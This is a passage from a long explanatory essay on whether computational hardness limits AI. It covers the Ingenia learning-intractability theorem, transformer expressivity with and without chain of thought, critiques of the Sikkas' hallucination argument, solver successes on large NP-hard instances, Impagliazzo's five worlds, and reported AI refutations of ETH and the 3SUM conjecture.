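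Some human behaviour may be hard to learn because people can carry out algorithms. Someone with pen and paper could compute a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be infeasible to invert, or encrypt a message with a one-time pad, which combines it with a secret random key. Without the key, neither a learner nor a human observer can predict the encrypted text, so failing to predict it doesn't make a machine less human-like. Guerzhoy therefore asks why any unlearnable part of the data would be interesting in itself. Learning may also become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps, and the training data may already contain working code for the well-known algorithms that people execute. Another obstacle to the hardness argument is that the formal definition averages over all situations, so a learner could fail completely on a small unlearnable part and still satisfy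 it.

The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations of its data over others. Convolutional neural networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, suit photographs because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image. A learner whose biases suit human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would take too long. Perhaps nobody will find such biases, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that they don't exist.

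Learning the human distribution alone can't be intractable in the technical sense. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates human behaviour, so a "learner" that ignores its data and prints that program solves the human case at once, even though nobody knows which learner that is. A repaired theorem would have to cover a whole family of distributions, perhaps those of all possible human-like minds. Even then, a learner that failed on some members of the family could still succeed on the human one.

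### The dispute since 2024

Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. According to Guerzhoy, both the original paper and a social media post by van Rooij point out that the proof covers only efficiently sampleable distributions. This is the nearest thing to a defence from the other side, and the restriction does make the theorem stronger, but most efficiently sampleable distributions still have nothing to do with people.

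Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion in a 2026 article for psychologists. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's announcement of the article, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", but does not respond to the objection. "Never" is also a stronger claim than the one in the 2024 paper, which was about the next few decades.

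*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have produced organisms with human-level language, so if producing such organisms is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a good reply to the 2024 abstract's claim that creating human-like cognition is "intrinsically" intractable. It is weaker against the narrower claim about learning from samples, since evolution didn't have to copy the behaviour of an existing species.

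None of this proves that machine learning can produce a human-like mind. As Guerzhoy acknowledges, nobody has shown whether the structure of human behaviour makes it learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it, which is fair if "inevitable" means guaranteed. But most forecasters claim only that AGI is likely, and a search can be likely to succeed without any guarantee, as searches for solutions to large satisfiability formulas regularly do. How far training on human data can go is an empirical question, and the Ingenia theorem gives no reason to expect a particular answer.

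### No Free Lunch

People make a similar mistake with an older result. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved "No Free Lunch" theorems for optimization, the search for inputs that give a function its best value. They showed that any two search methods perform equally well after the same number of queries when averaged over all possible functions on a finite set.

A small case illustrates the version for learning. Suppose a learner has seen the correct label, 0 or 1, for seven of the eight three-bit strings. Exactly two functions fit those seven labels, and they disagree about the eighth string. Averaged over both functions, any guess about that string is right half the time, whatever method produced it.

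*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a technical note on limits that apply to every AI, explains why the theorem doesn't support two conclusions that some draw from it, that general intelligence is impossible and that no learning method can really be better than another. The theorem gives equal weight to every function, while the problems people care about tend to have structure, such as nearby inputs having similar outputs. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to label all strings of 20 bits, and fewer than 2^100,001 programs of up to 100,000 bits, so almost every labelling is noise that no program of that length can reproduce. A method can do badly on this noise and still do well on everything else. The note cites a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which neural networks memorized random labels, from which there was nothing general to learn, yet generalized well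 from structured data. General intelligence requires good performance across the problems of some world, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

Hirahara's theorem is a more serious obstacle than No Free Lunch because it applies even when a short, efficient and perfectly accurate program exists. In that case, the bottleneck is computation time rather than data. If the program has at most a million bits, standard learning theory implies that about 70 million samples are enough. With 99% probability, any program within that size limit that fits them all will be right at least 99% of the time on new cases. A computer with unlimited time could find one by trying every program. How quickly a learner can find one depends on what it already assumes about where to look.

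## The claim that language models cannot do enough computation per answer

The Ingenia theorem is about how much computation it takes to find a program that behaves as people do. A separate argument is about how much computation a trained language model does when it runs. The model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, and in 2025 two authors concluded that it cannot carry out or check tasks that need more.

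### How a transformer produces text

Today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The input is a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network turns each token into a vector of d numbers. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers (Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026). In each layer, an operation called attention compares the vector at each position with those at earlier positions and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. A second operation then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the last position to choose one new token, which completes one pass. It then adds the token to its input and starts the next pass.

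With N tokens, attention makes up to about N² comparisons per layer, and each takes about d multiplications, where d is the model's dimension. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, therefore estimate that a model performs roughly N² × d operations, whatever the tokens are. On a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, they measured exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for each of two 17-token prompts, a request to explain renewable energy and a small algebra problem.

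### The Sikkas' argument

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka infer that a model can't correctly carry out a task that takes more than N² × d steps. According to their theorem, a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than the prompt length N. Their proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems with more time. They add a corollary that one AI agent can't reliably verify another's work on such a task.

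The paper's examples are listing every possible string of k tokens, multiplying two matrices by the usual n³ method, and confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. According to the paper, confirming this means comparing the route with about 10^17 others.

The paper attracted little attention until Wired featured it in early 2026. Landymore then covered it on the website Futurism in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, which included Vishal Sikka's remark to Wired that "there is no way they can be reliable". The headline is stronger than Sikka's position, as the article later quotes him as saying that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations".

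The argument's main mistake is to treat the computation for one token as the computation for a whole answer. The measured 109 billion operations come to 6.4 billion per input token, or about two for each of the model's 3.2 billion parameters, which is the computation in a single pass. A 1,000-token answer needs about 1,000 passes. In yonkeltron's forum thread on *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compares the argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

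The theorem also doesn't cover some of the examples given for it. Two n × n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that spells them out has at least 2n² tokens. For n = 100, the usual method takes a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million even before multiplying by d. With n tokens to choose from, the number of strings of length k is n^k, which takes a few multiplications to compute, although the Sikkas say a model can't work it out. Listing all the strings is slow for any computer because the list is long. The time hierarchy theorem also doesn't show that matrix multiplication or route planning is among the problems that need more time.

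The corollary assumes that checking a solution takes as long as finding it, which is false for 3-SAT and many other problems. The route example is better, since nobody knows of a short, easily checked proof that a route is the shortest. That makes the check hard for people and ordinary computers too. But 20 cities don't require 10^17 comparisons, because an exact method that Held and Karp published in 1962 takes about 20² × 2^20, or 400 million, steps.

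That is far less than the 109 billion operations in the Llama measurement, yet nobody would expect the model to find the shortest route in one pass. A pass is limited more by how many operations can happen one after another than by the total number of operations.

### The limit on a single pass

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from an earlier proof by the same two researchers that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it within certain limits on size and depth. A majority gate outputs true when more than half of its inputs are true. For inputs of length n, the circuit may have any polynomial number of gates, but its depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however large n gets. The circuit can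 therefore do a very large number of simple operations in parallel, but only in a fixed number of rounds. This is enough to add or multiply two numbers or to find the median of a list.

The result assumes that the network's numbers have at most about log n bits of precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the precision is fixed, a pass can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

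Theorists believe that keeping track of five cups as they are rearranged is a task outside TC0. The input is a list of n rearrangements, such as "swap the first and third cups, then move the last to the front", and the output is where each cup ends up. A person can do this easily by following the rearrangements one at a time. A parallel machine can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 rearrangements and 20 rounds for about a million. Nobody knows how to do it in a fixed number of rounds, however large n is. The conjecture that this is impossible is written TC0 ≠ NC1, where NC1 is a class of circuits whose depth may grow with log n.

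The conjecture is unproved, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC0 = P remains possible. If the conjecture holds, one pass can do much less than an ordinary computer, which can track the cups in linear time with a short program. The limit comes from the fixed number of layers and has little to do with the hardness of problems such as 3-SAT.

In theory, a few more passes don't help. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any procedure with a constant number of passes is still a shallow circuit. It also cites a result that, on a version of the cup task with 60 possible outcomes, such a procedure does practically no better than guessing once the list is long enough. This result too must depend on an unproved conjecture, because a shallow circuit could solve the task if TC0 equalled NC1. How long the list must be depends on the number of layers, so a deep model may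 still manage short lists in one pass.

### What written steps add

A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Every token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the number of rounds grows with the length of the text. In the cup task, the model can write the current order of the cups after each rearrangement, so each pass has to apply only one rearrangement to the latest order.

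Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records what the machine wrote and how its read-write head moved. To find out what is on the tape under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote then. They also show that if a transformer writes t tokens on an input of length n, a Turing machine can simulate it in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Together with results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, this gives the following picture.

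| Tokens before the answer, for input length n | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or a fixed number | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most those that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Includes the cup task and everything else a finite-state machine can do, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything any computer can solve |

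The constructions behind these results use an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified network, and their precision has to grow with the logarithm of the total text length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that T written steps can still simulate a circuit of T gates with fixed precision and vectors whose length grows only with log n. All of these are existence results, so they don't guarantee that training will find the right network.

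The Sikkas doubt that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, escape the limit they describe. They first object that each step still does the same bounded amount of computation, but the Turing machine construction shows that a long computation can consist entirely of small steps. They also object that models can't write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks, and this is a real constraint. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) quantify it in *Reasoning About Reasoning*. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) steps and each pass through the model takes about n², the chain of thought needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens. For a task that requires n³ steps, that minimum is only about n tokens, roughly the length of the prompt. For NP-hard problems, no chain of polynomial length is enough in the worst case unless P = NP.

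*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves a correct counterpart to the Sikkas' theorem. For any reasonable budget of r(n) ≥ n tokens and any ε > 0, some problems cannot be solved within the budget but can be solved with r(n)^(1 + ε) tokens. For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n tokens. Every budget therefore leaves some problems unsolved, but any problem that a computer can solve can be solved within some budget.

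### Multiplying two long numbers

Multiplication shows how much difference intermediate steps make. In 4,738 × 6,259 = 29,655,142, the last digit depends only on 8 × 9 = 72, but the thousands digit depends on all eight digits of the two numbers being multiplied. The products in its column, 8 × 6, 3 × 2, 7 × 5 and 4 × 9, add up to 125. A carry of 10 from the columns to the right brings the total to 135, so the digit is 5. For two 1,000-digit numbers, the corresponding middle digit depends on 1,000 products plus a carry from 499,500 others. A model that gives this digit immediately must do all of this computation within its fixed number of layers.

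A model that writes out its steps can multiply two N-digit numbers by working out one product of digits at a time and keeping a running total. This takes about N² steps, or a million for 1,000-digit numbers. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method based on the Fourier transform that needs only about N log N tokens. It also proves that computing a middle digit of the product requires a number of tokens at least proportional to N. This lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it applies to the worst case and to a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to only one position.

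Multiplication is in TC0, so the theory in the previous section doesn't rule out a transformer doing it in one pass. The practical obstacle seems to be learning. Amiri and colleagues argue that transformers have trouble learning functions whose output changes when almost any input digit changes. They trained small transformers to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits. The networks failed to generalize without intermediate steps, making most of their errors in the middle digits, but succeeded at every length with the N log N steps.

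A model that can run code can avoid all this by copying the two numbers into a one-line program, which an ordinary computer runs in well under a millisecond. Tools also help with the length limit. A model that can hold a million tokens can write at most about a million steps, while a processor executes billions of instructions a second. Repeated calls help too, because the model can save its intermediate results in a file and continue from there with an empty context. The Sikkas accept that several models together can do more than one can.

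### Evidence from recent models

In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal cited a finding by Dziri and colleagues that GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer sequences of dependent steps. Newer models have largely overcome this on the tasks researchers have tested, provided they can write out their reasoning. Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, which newer models have since surpassed, three tasks that require combining information from the whole input, including deciding whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros and whether a path connects two points in a network. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew towards 101 items. Even the lowest reasoning setting made it nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the input. This is consistent with their proof that, in a simplified model of a transformer, these tasks need a number of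 tokens at least proportional to input size.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did less well. On the larger bit strings it wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens but was right only about three quarters of the time, so a model with enough tokens to compute the answer can still get it wrong.

He et al. deleted the chains of thought that open models had written, and the models' accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as deleting the whole chain.

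Other experiments suggest that the text matters less. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes one in which rows of dots worked in place of readable reasoning, and another in which 30% to 60% of the steps had hardly any effect on the answer. The theory is compatible with both sets of findings. Dots give a network more room for parallel work, but as Amiri and colleagues note, any polynomial number of them still leaves it within TC0. Dots therefore can't replace steps that build on one another. A chain can also contain many steps that hardly affect the answer, even if the answer depends on the others.

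The Sikkas' evidence on reasoning models was a 2025 Apple study in which the models' accuracy collapsed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Moving 10 disks takes 1,023 moves and moving 20 takes 1,048,575, so the full solution eventually exceeds any token budget, although each move is easy to find. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a training quirk and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in a single attempt. According to Bubeck, it used only its chain of thought, without a proof checker.

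## The view that hardness leaves superhuman AI possible

Writing out intermediate steps and using tools can lift the limits that come from a transformer's design. If P ≠ NP, the limits that come from NP-hardness apply to every design, but they apply to people too. In his 2017 survey of the P versus NP problem, Aaronson argued that robots wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution.

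A proof that P = NP wouldn't guarantee superhuman machines either. Aaronson points out that even a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would automate only creative work whose results a program can check quickly. The algorithm could find a Mozart-quality symphony only if someone had a program that recognizes one. Training a neural network on experts' preferences might produce such a program, but only testing would show how well it worked.

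*Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen's essay, supports the same view by comparing animals. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Each step up in intelligence seems to take many more neurons than the last, yet of these three animals, only humans have remade the planet. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse. With 1,200 times more computing power, an exhaustive search could handle 3-SAT formulas with only 10 more variables, which is a poor measure of the difference between people and mice. Neuron counts are a crude measure of computing power. Human brains also differ from mouse brains in structure, but an AI could differ from a human brain in structure too.

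The argument from hardness that Gwern reconstructs fails if any one of its premises is false, so Gwern has the easier side of the dispute. Refuting it removes one reason to think that AI won't be powerful, but doesn't show that AI will be.

### Large instances that computers have solved

An agent needs to solve only the instances of a problem that it meets, not every possible one, and computers have solved some very large instances. The largest solved travelling salesperson instance listed in *Complexity no Bar to AI* has 85,900 cities. They can be visited in more than 10^386,000 orders, and the Held–Karp method would need more than 2^85,900 steps.

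The team that found the shortest tour in 2006 started from a linear program, a relaxed version of the problem whose solution may include fractions of a road. The best relaxed solution is never longer than the best tour, so its length is a lower bound. The team then repeatedly added conditions that every real tour meets but the current relaxed solution did not, each of which could raise the bound. When that stopped working, they split the problem into cases. Once the bound reached the length of a tour they had already found, that tour had to be the shortest.

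The same kind of bound can show how close an imperfect tour is to the shortest one. Nobody knows the shortest route through the 1,904,711 cities of the "World Tour" instance, but Gwern reports that a tour known by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the optimum. On a 1,000-kilometre route, that gap would be less than 500 metres.

SAT solvers, programs that decide satisfiability, provide similar evidence. Most guess the value of one variable and fill in every other value that the guess forces. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it, adds a condition that forbids that combination, and returns to an earlier guess. One contradiction can rule out an enormous number of assignments. Engineers routinely use these solvers in computer security and to check software.

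Gwern cites a 2012 planning paper by Jussi Rintanen, in which a program translates the question "Is there a plan with this many steps?" into a formula for a solver. For a satellite-scheduling task from a planning competition, the formula had 19.89 million variables and 70 million conditions. The solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to take back a guess. For an airport task, whose formula had 1.12 million variables, it proved that no plan of a certain length existed. Rintanen calls these extreme cases and says fewer than 2 million variables is more typical.

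The same kind of program fails on some much smaller formulas. For example, the claim that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes, with no two sharing, can be written as a formula with 380 variables and 3,630 conditions. The claim is obviously false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the form of reasoning behind standard solvers needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas. As the formulas grow, they soon become impractical to refute unless programmers add a method for counting or for exploiting symmetry. Random 3-SAT formulas near the peak of difficulty are also hard to refute. Survey propagation can't prove that such a formula has no solution, and the programs that can do so have trouble beyond several hundred variables.

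Experience with solvers therefore gives mixed evidence about hardness in practice. Aaronson (2019), in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, remarks that for every practical person who finds it obvious that P ≠ NP "in real life", there is another who finds the opposite obvious, partly because SAT solvers work so well. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) takes the middle position that a proof of NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up and is now a reason to try other approaches.

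Gwern describes these successes as good average-case performance. In an online discussion of *Complexity no Bar to AI*, one reader objected that "average" means little without a stated distribution. The criticism is fair, because the solved instances show that many problems from planning, logistics and engineering are easy, but an AI's future problems may not resemble them.

Aaronson also thinks that a selection effect makes NP problems look easier in practice than they are, because people don't attempt searches they believe to be hopeless. One of the survey's examples is a brute-force search for a formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with at most a billion lines. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines of formal code. They didn't use brute force, so Aaronson's point stands. But the result shows that a better,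 though imperfect, method can solve an instance that is out of reach for exhaustive search, which is what the case for superhuman AI requires.

### Randomness, specialization and changing the problem

Some algorithms save time by allowing a tiny risk of error. To test whether a 600-digit number is prime, the Miller–Rabin test picks a random number and does a short calculation with it. Every prime passes, while a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. A composite number's chance of passing 50 rounds is below 1 in 10^30, far less than the chance of a hardware fault. Randomness probably doesn't make NP-hard problems tractable, though, because theorists conjecture that every problem a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time is also in P. Primality testing, for example, was proved to be in P in 2002.

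Specialization can help more. Any method that sorts a million items purely by comparing pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But a program sorting a million people by age in years can count how many there are of each age in one pass, then put everyone in place in a second pass. The theorem about comparisons still holds, but it doesn't apply to this method, which relies on ages being small whole numbers.

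An agent can also replace a hard task with an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way by sight, so the owner puts barcodes on the floor. *Complexity no Bar to AI* applies this idea to prediction, citing Freeman Dyson's account of John von Neumann's remark that people would predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. If an AI couldn't predict a chaotic system, it might control the system instead.

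An online commenter who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, objected that hard problems come up very naturally, and that some can't be avoided by control because they aren't unstable in the first place. Gwern replied that the commenter's main example, evaluating random Go positions, does not come up naturally. Neither offered a survey of real tasks, so it is still unclear how often an agent can swap a hard problem for an easy one.

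The last resort is to use more resources. The 85,900-city computation took about 136 years of processor time. A company with a million processors could supply that much in 71 minutes, if the work divided perfectly. Gwern notes that technology companies already control millions of processor cores. Extra computing power helps a great deal when running time is polynomial but much less when it is exponential.

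### Chess and Go

Perfect play provably takes exponential time in n × n chess and in n × n Go under Japanese rules. Under rules that forbid returning to any earlier position, n × n Go is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, so theorists presume that it is intractable too. Yet machines have been far better than people at both games for years. By 2018, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, even a human expert working with a Go program did not improve the program's play.

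The hardness theorems for games such as Go don't rule out superhuman play, because they describe how difficulty grows with the size of the board, while people play on a board of fixed size. Nobody has solved Go on the standard 19 × 19 board, which has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. The best programs examine a tiny fraction of these positions and use neural networks to estimate which moves are promising. They play imperfectly, but their errors are smaller or rarer than a person's.

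lazygraduatestudent uses Go to separate two claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose that someone sets up a random Go position and asks who would win with perfect play, and by how much. The commenter guesses that a superintelligence could turn the whole galaxy into a quantum computer and still not find out. But the same AI could beat every human from that position, because people can't work out perfect play either. Both halves of this are plausible, though the first is a guess and no theorem covers boards of a fixed size.

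Success at games is limited evidence about other tasks, because in games a program can play itself millions of times and the rules immediately determine who won. But this success does show that superhuman performance doesn't require an efficient solution to the general problem, a point Myhrvold's and Walsh's arguments tend to leave out.

### Problems that are hard even to approximate

Approximation is not always available, as the travelling salesperson problem with arbitrary distances shows. Take a network of n towns in which roads join only some pairs. Deciding whether a round trip along the roads can visit every town exactly once is NP-complete. Now set the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and to 1,000n otherwise. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n. If not, every tour includes at least one long leg and is longer than 1,000n. An algorithm that always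 came within a factor of 1,000 of the optimum would therefore determine whether the round trip exists, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP.

The shortest tour is easier to approximate with real distances between towns, because going directly from one town to another is never longer than going through a third. With that restriction, a method from 1976 guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that, for points on a flat map, polynomial time is enough to find a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest.

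The PCP theorem of 1992 showed that many other problems are hard to approximate. One version gives a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT formulas to other 3-SAT formulas. The translation keeps satisfiable formulas satisfiable and turns unsatisfiable ones, even those where the best assignment fails only one condition, into formulas where every assignment fails at least some fixed share of the conditions, say 1%. An algorithm that could always meet more than 99% of the conditions in a satisfiable formula could then distinguish the two kinds of formula, and so solve 3-SAT. Håstad's seven-eighths result widens the gap from 1% to almost 12.5%, which is as wide as it can be.

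AI has recently strengthened this side of the argument. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for a whole range of approximation problems, doing even slightly better than one of the main existing techniques is NP-hard.

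One example is Max-Cut, the task of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A random split cuts half the links on average, and a method from 1995 guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The new result implies that guaranteeing any fixed amount more than that is NP-hard.

These theorems refute the claim that a good approximation is always feasible. But they concern worst cases, so a solver may do far better than seven eighths on every formula an engineer gives it. Where approximation is hard, it is hard for people too, so the theorems limit how good an AI can be without limiting how far it can surpass humans.

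### Ciphers and Impagliazzo's five worlds

Cryptography is the best example of hardness that clever methods don't get around in practice, and Aaronson notes that the whole field exists to create such problems. Trying every 128-bit key at 10^18 keys a second would take about 10 trillion years. lazygraduatestudent concludes that people could probably keep their messages secret even from a superintelligence, if they used simple enough devices. Gwern answers that an attacker would go around the cipher, for example by breaking into a laptop or recording the sound of its keyboard, as intelligence agencies already do. lazygraduatestudent replies that an AI that needs physical access is not omnipotent, and that people then know what to guard. The two mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about how much a mathematical limit matters when the rest of the system is weak.

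Even the mathematical limit is uncertain, because P ≠ NP is not enough to make ciphers secure. A cipher's designer needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. Formally, f is one-way if it takes polynomial time to compute and, for every polynomial-time algorithm A and every fixed d,

Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] < 1/n^d

for random x of length n, once n is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Whoever chooses the primes can produce a hard problem together with its answer, which P ≠ NP alone doesn't provide.

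In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists could prove. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) lists them in ascending order of hardness.

| World | What is true there | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Finding an answer is about as easy as checking one, and ciphers of the usual kind fail |
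| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but NP problems are easy on average for every distribution that a program can sample efficiently | Hard instances exist, but people and machines would rarely come across them |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Many practical problems may be hard, and nobody can use that hardness to keep secrets |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | People who already share a secret key can communicate securely |
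| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Strangers can communicate securely without meeting first |

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expected such a proof before long, writing in November 2026 after AI systems had proved several related lower bounds. The proof would not settle whether we live in Heuristica, where a competent AI could ignore NP-hardness nearly all the time. Public-key encryption would also still rest on what Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, describes as shaky assumptions, some of which AI has already helped to break.

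Anyone who thinks hardness will hold AI back in practice is therefore assuming at least Pessiland, where some distribution of instances is hard. Even that isn't quite enough, because the hard distribution need not be one that matters for designing chips, planning a campaign or improving an AI. Cryptomania would guarantee that people can create problems an AI can't solve, but not that such problems arise in nature or the economy.

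### Whether small advantages compound

Suppose that hardness does keep the best agent only slightly ahead on each task. The effects could still be large if small advantages add up. *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates this with chess ratings. The chess program Komodo had a rating of about 3358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of

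1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches. (Real chess has many draws, which count as half a point, so the figures are only illustrative.)

Tasks with many steps can magnify a difference in the same way. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 2% of steps completes a 100-step task about 13% of the time. At 1% the success rate is 37%, and at 0.1% it is 90%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and can't be corrected, so they often overstate the difference.

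Gwern's business example is a shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of inefficiency from its planning. If the company spends 96 cents for every dollar it earns, cutting its costs by 1% raises profits by 24%. But rivals may soon buy the same software, and then customers get most of the benefit. Good existing methods also leave less inefficiency to remove. For example, a superintelligence could shorten the 1.9-million-city tour by at most 0.0474%. The success of imperfect methods is evidence that hardness doesn't stop machines, but in cases like this, that success also leaves a more intelligent machine with little to gain.

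AI has other advantages that don't depend on solving harder instances. Producing a human Go champion takes at least 15 years and a large population of children to choose from, but anyone with a champion Go program can copy it to another computer. Gwern argues that millions of human-level AIs could transform society through numbers alone. That would contradict the argument's seventh premise, that many AIs with small individual effects have a small combined effect.

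Whether advantages compound in a given field is an empirical question that complexity theory can't settle. Gwern accepts this in the essay's conclusion and calls for a much more detailed analysis to connect computing resources with performance on real tasks, and performance with economic or military results. The essay doesn't provide that analysis, so its examples show that compounding is possible but not how common it is.

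The need for physical experiments may limit AI more than computation does. A reader in the online discussion of *Complexity no Bar to AI* pointed out that even an efficient heuristic needs data, and that some data take a long time to collect. In this reader's example, particle physicists have to wait for someone to build an accelerator, and better algorithms or faster processors don't shorten the wait. A better AI might design more informative experiments or learn more from existing data, and simulation can replace experiments in some fields. Simulation works perfectly for Go, where the program has the complete rules, but much less well for a human cell or a society.

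## Whether the hardness assumptions are true, and at what input sizes they matter

Most of the hardness results that people cite about AI depend on unproved assumptions. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The refutation did not make any practical solver faster, because the new algorithms are faster than the old ones only on formulas far too large to write down.

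### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The 1.307^n method is consistent with this, since 1.307^n equals 2^(0.386n). ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still hold if 3-SAT took only 2^√n steps.

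A strong version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each condition may mention up to k variables. It states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, exhaustive search is close to optimal for large k.

Theorists used these hypotheses because they gave sharper results than P ≠ NP does. For example, to find k people among n who all know each other, one can try every group of k, which takes about n^k steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that this is essentially optimal under ETH. P ≠ NP alone isn't known to imply that.

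The main evidence for such hypotheses was that many able people had failed to find faster algorithms. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from about two years earlier on why researchers believed several of these hypotheses. The notes give a second and better reason to believe P ≠ NP, which is that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would also solve every other problem in NP. The author regretted that nothing similar supported the 3SUM conjecture that deciding whether any three of n given whole numbers add up to zero takes about n^2 steps.

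The 3SUM conjecture was also refuted in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in a blog post that Virginia Williams and Josh Alman solved the problem in about n^1.9992 steps, with the crucial idea coming from an Anthropic model. For a billion numbers, that is 1.6% fewer steps than n^2, before counting constant factors. The improvement is tiny, but a long record of human failure to find faster algorithms is clearly weaker evidence of hardness now that AI systems are searching too.

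### Counting solutions with a network of tables

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic published the next day. Both algorithms count all the satisfying assignments of a formula, which also shows whether there are any. Apart from a polynomial factor, they take

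2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

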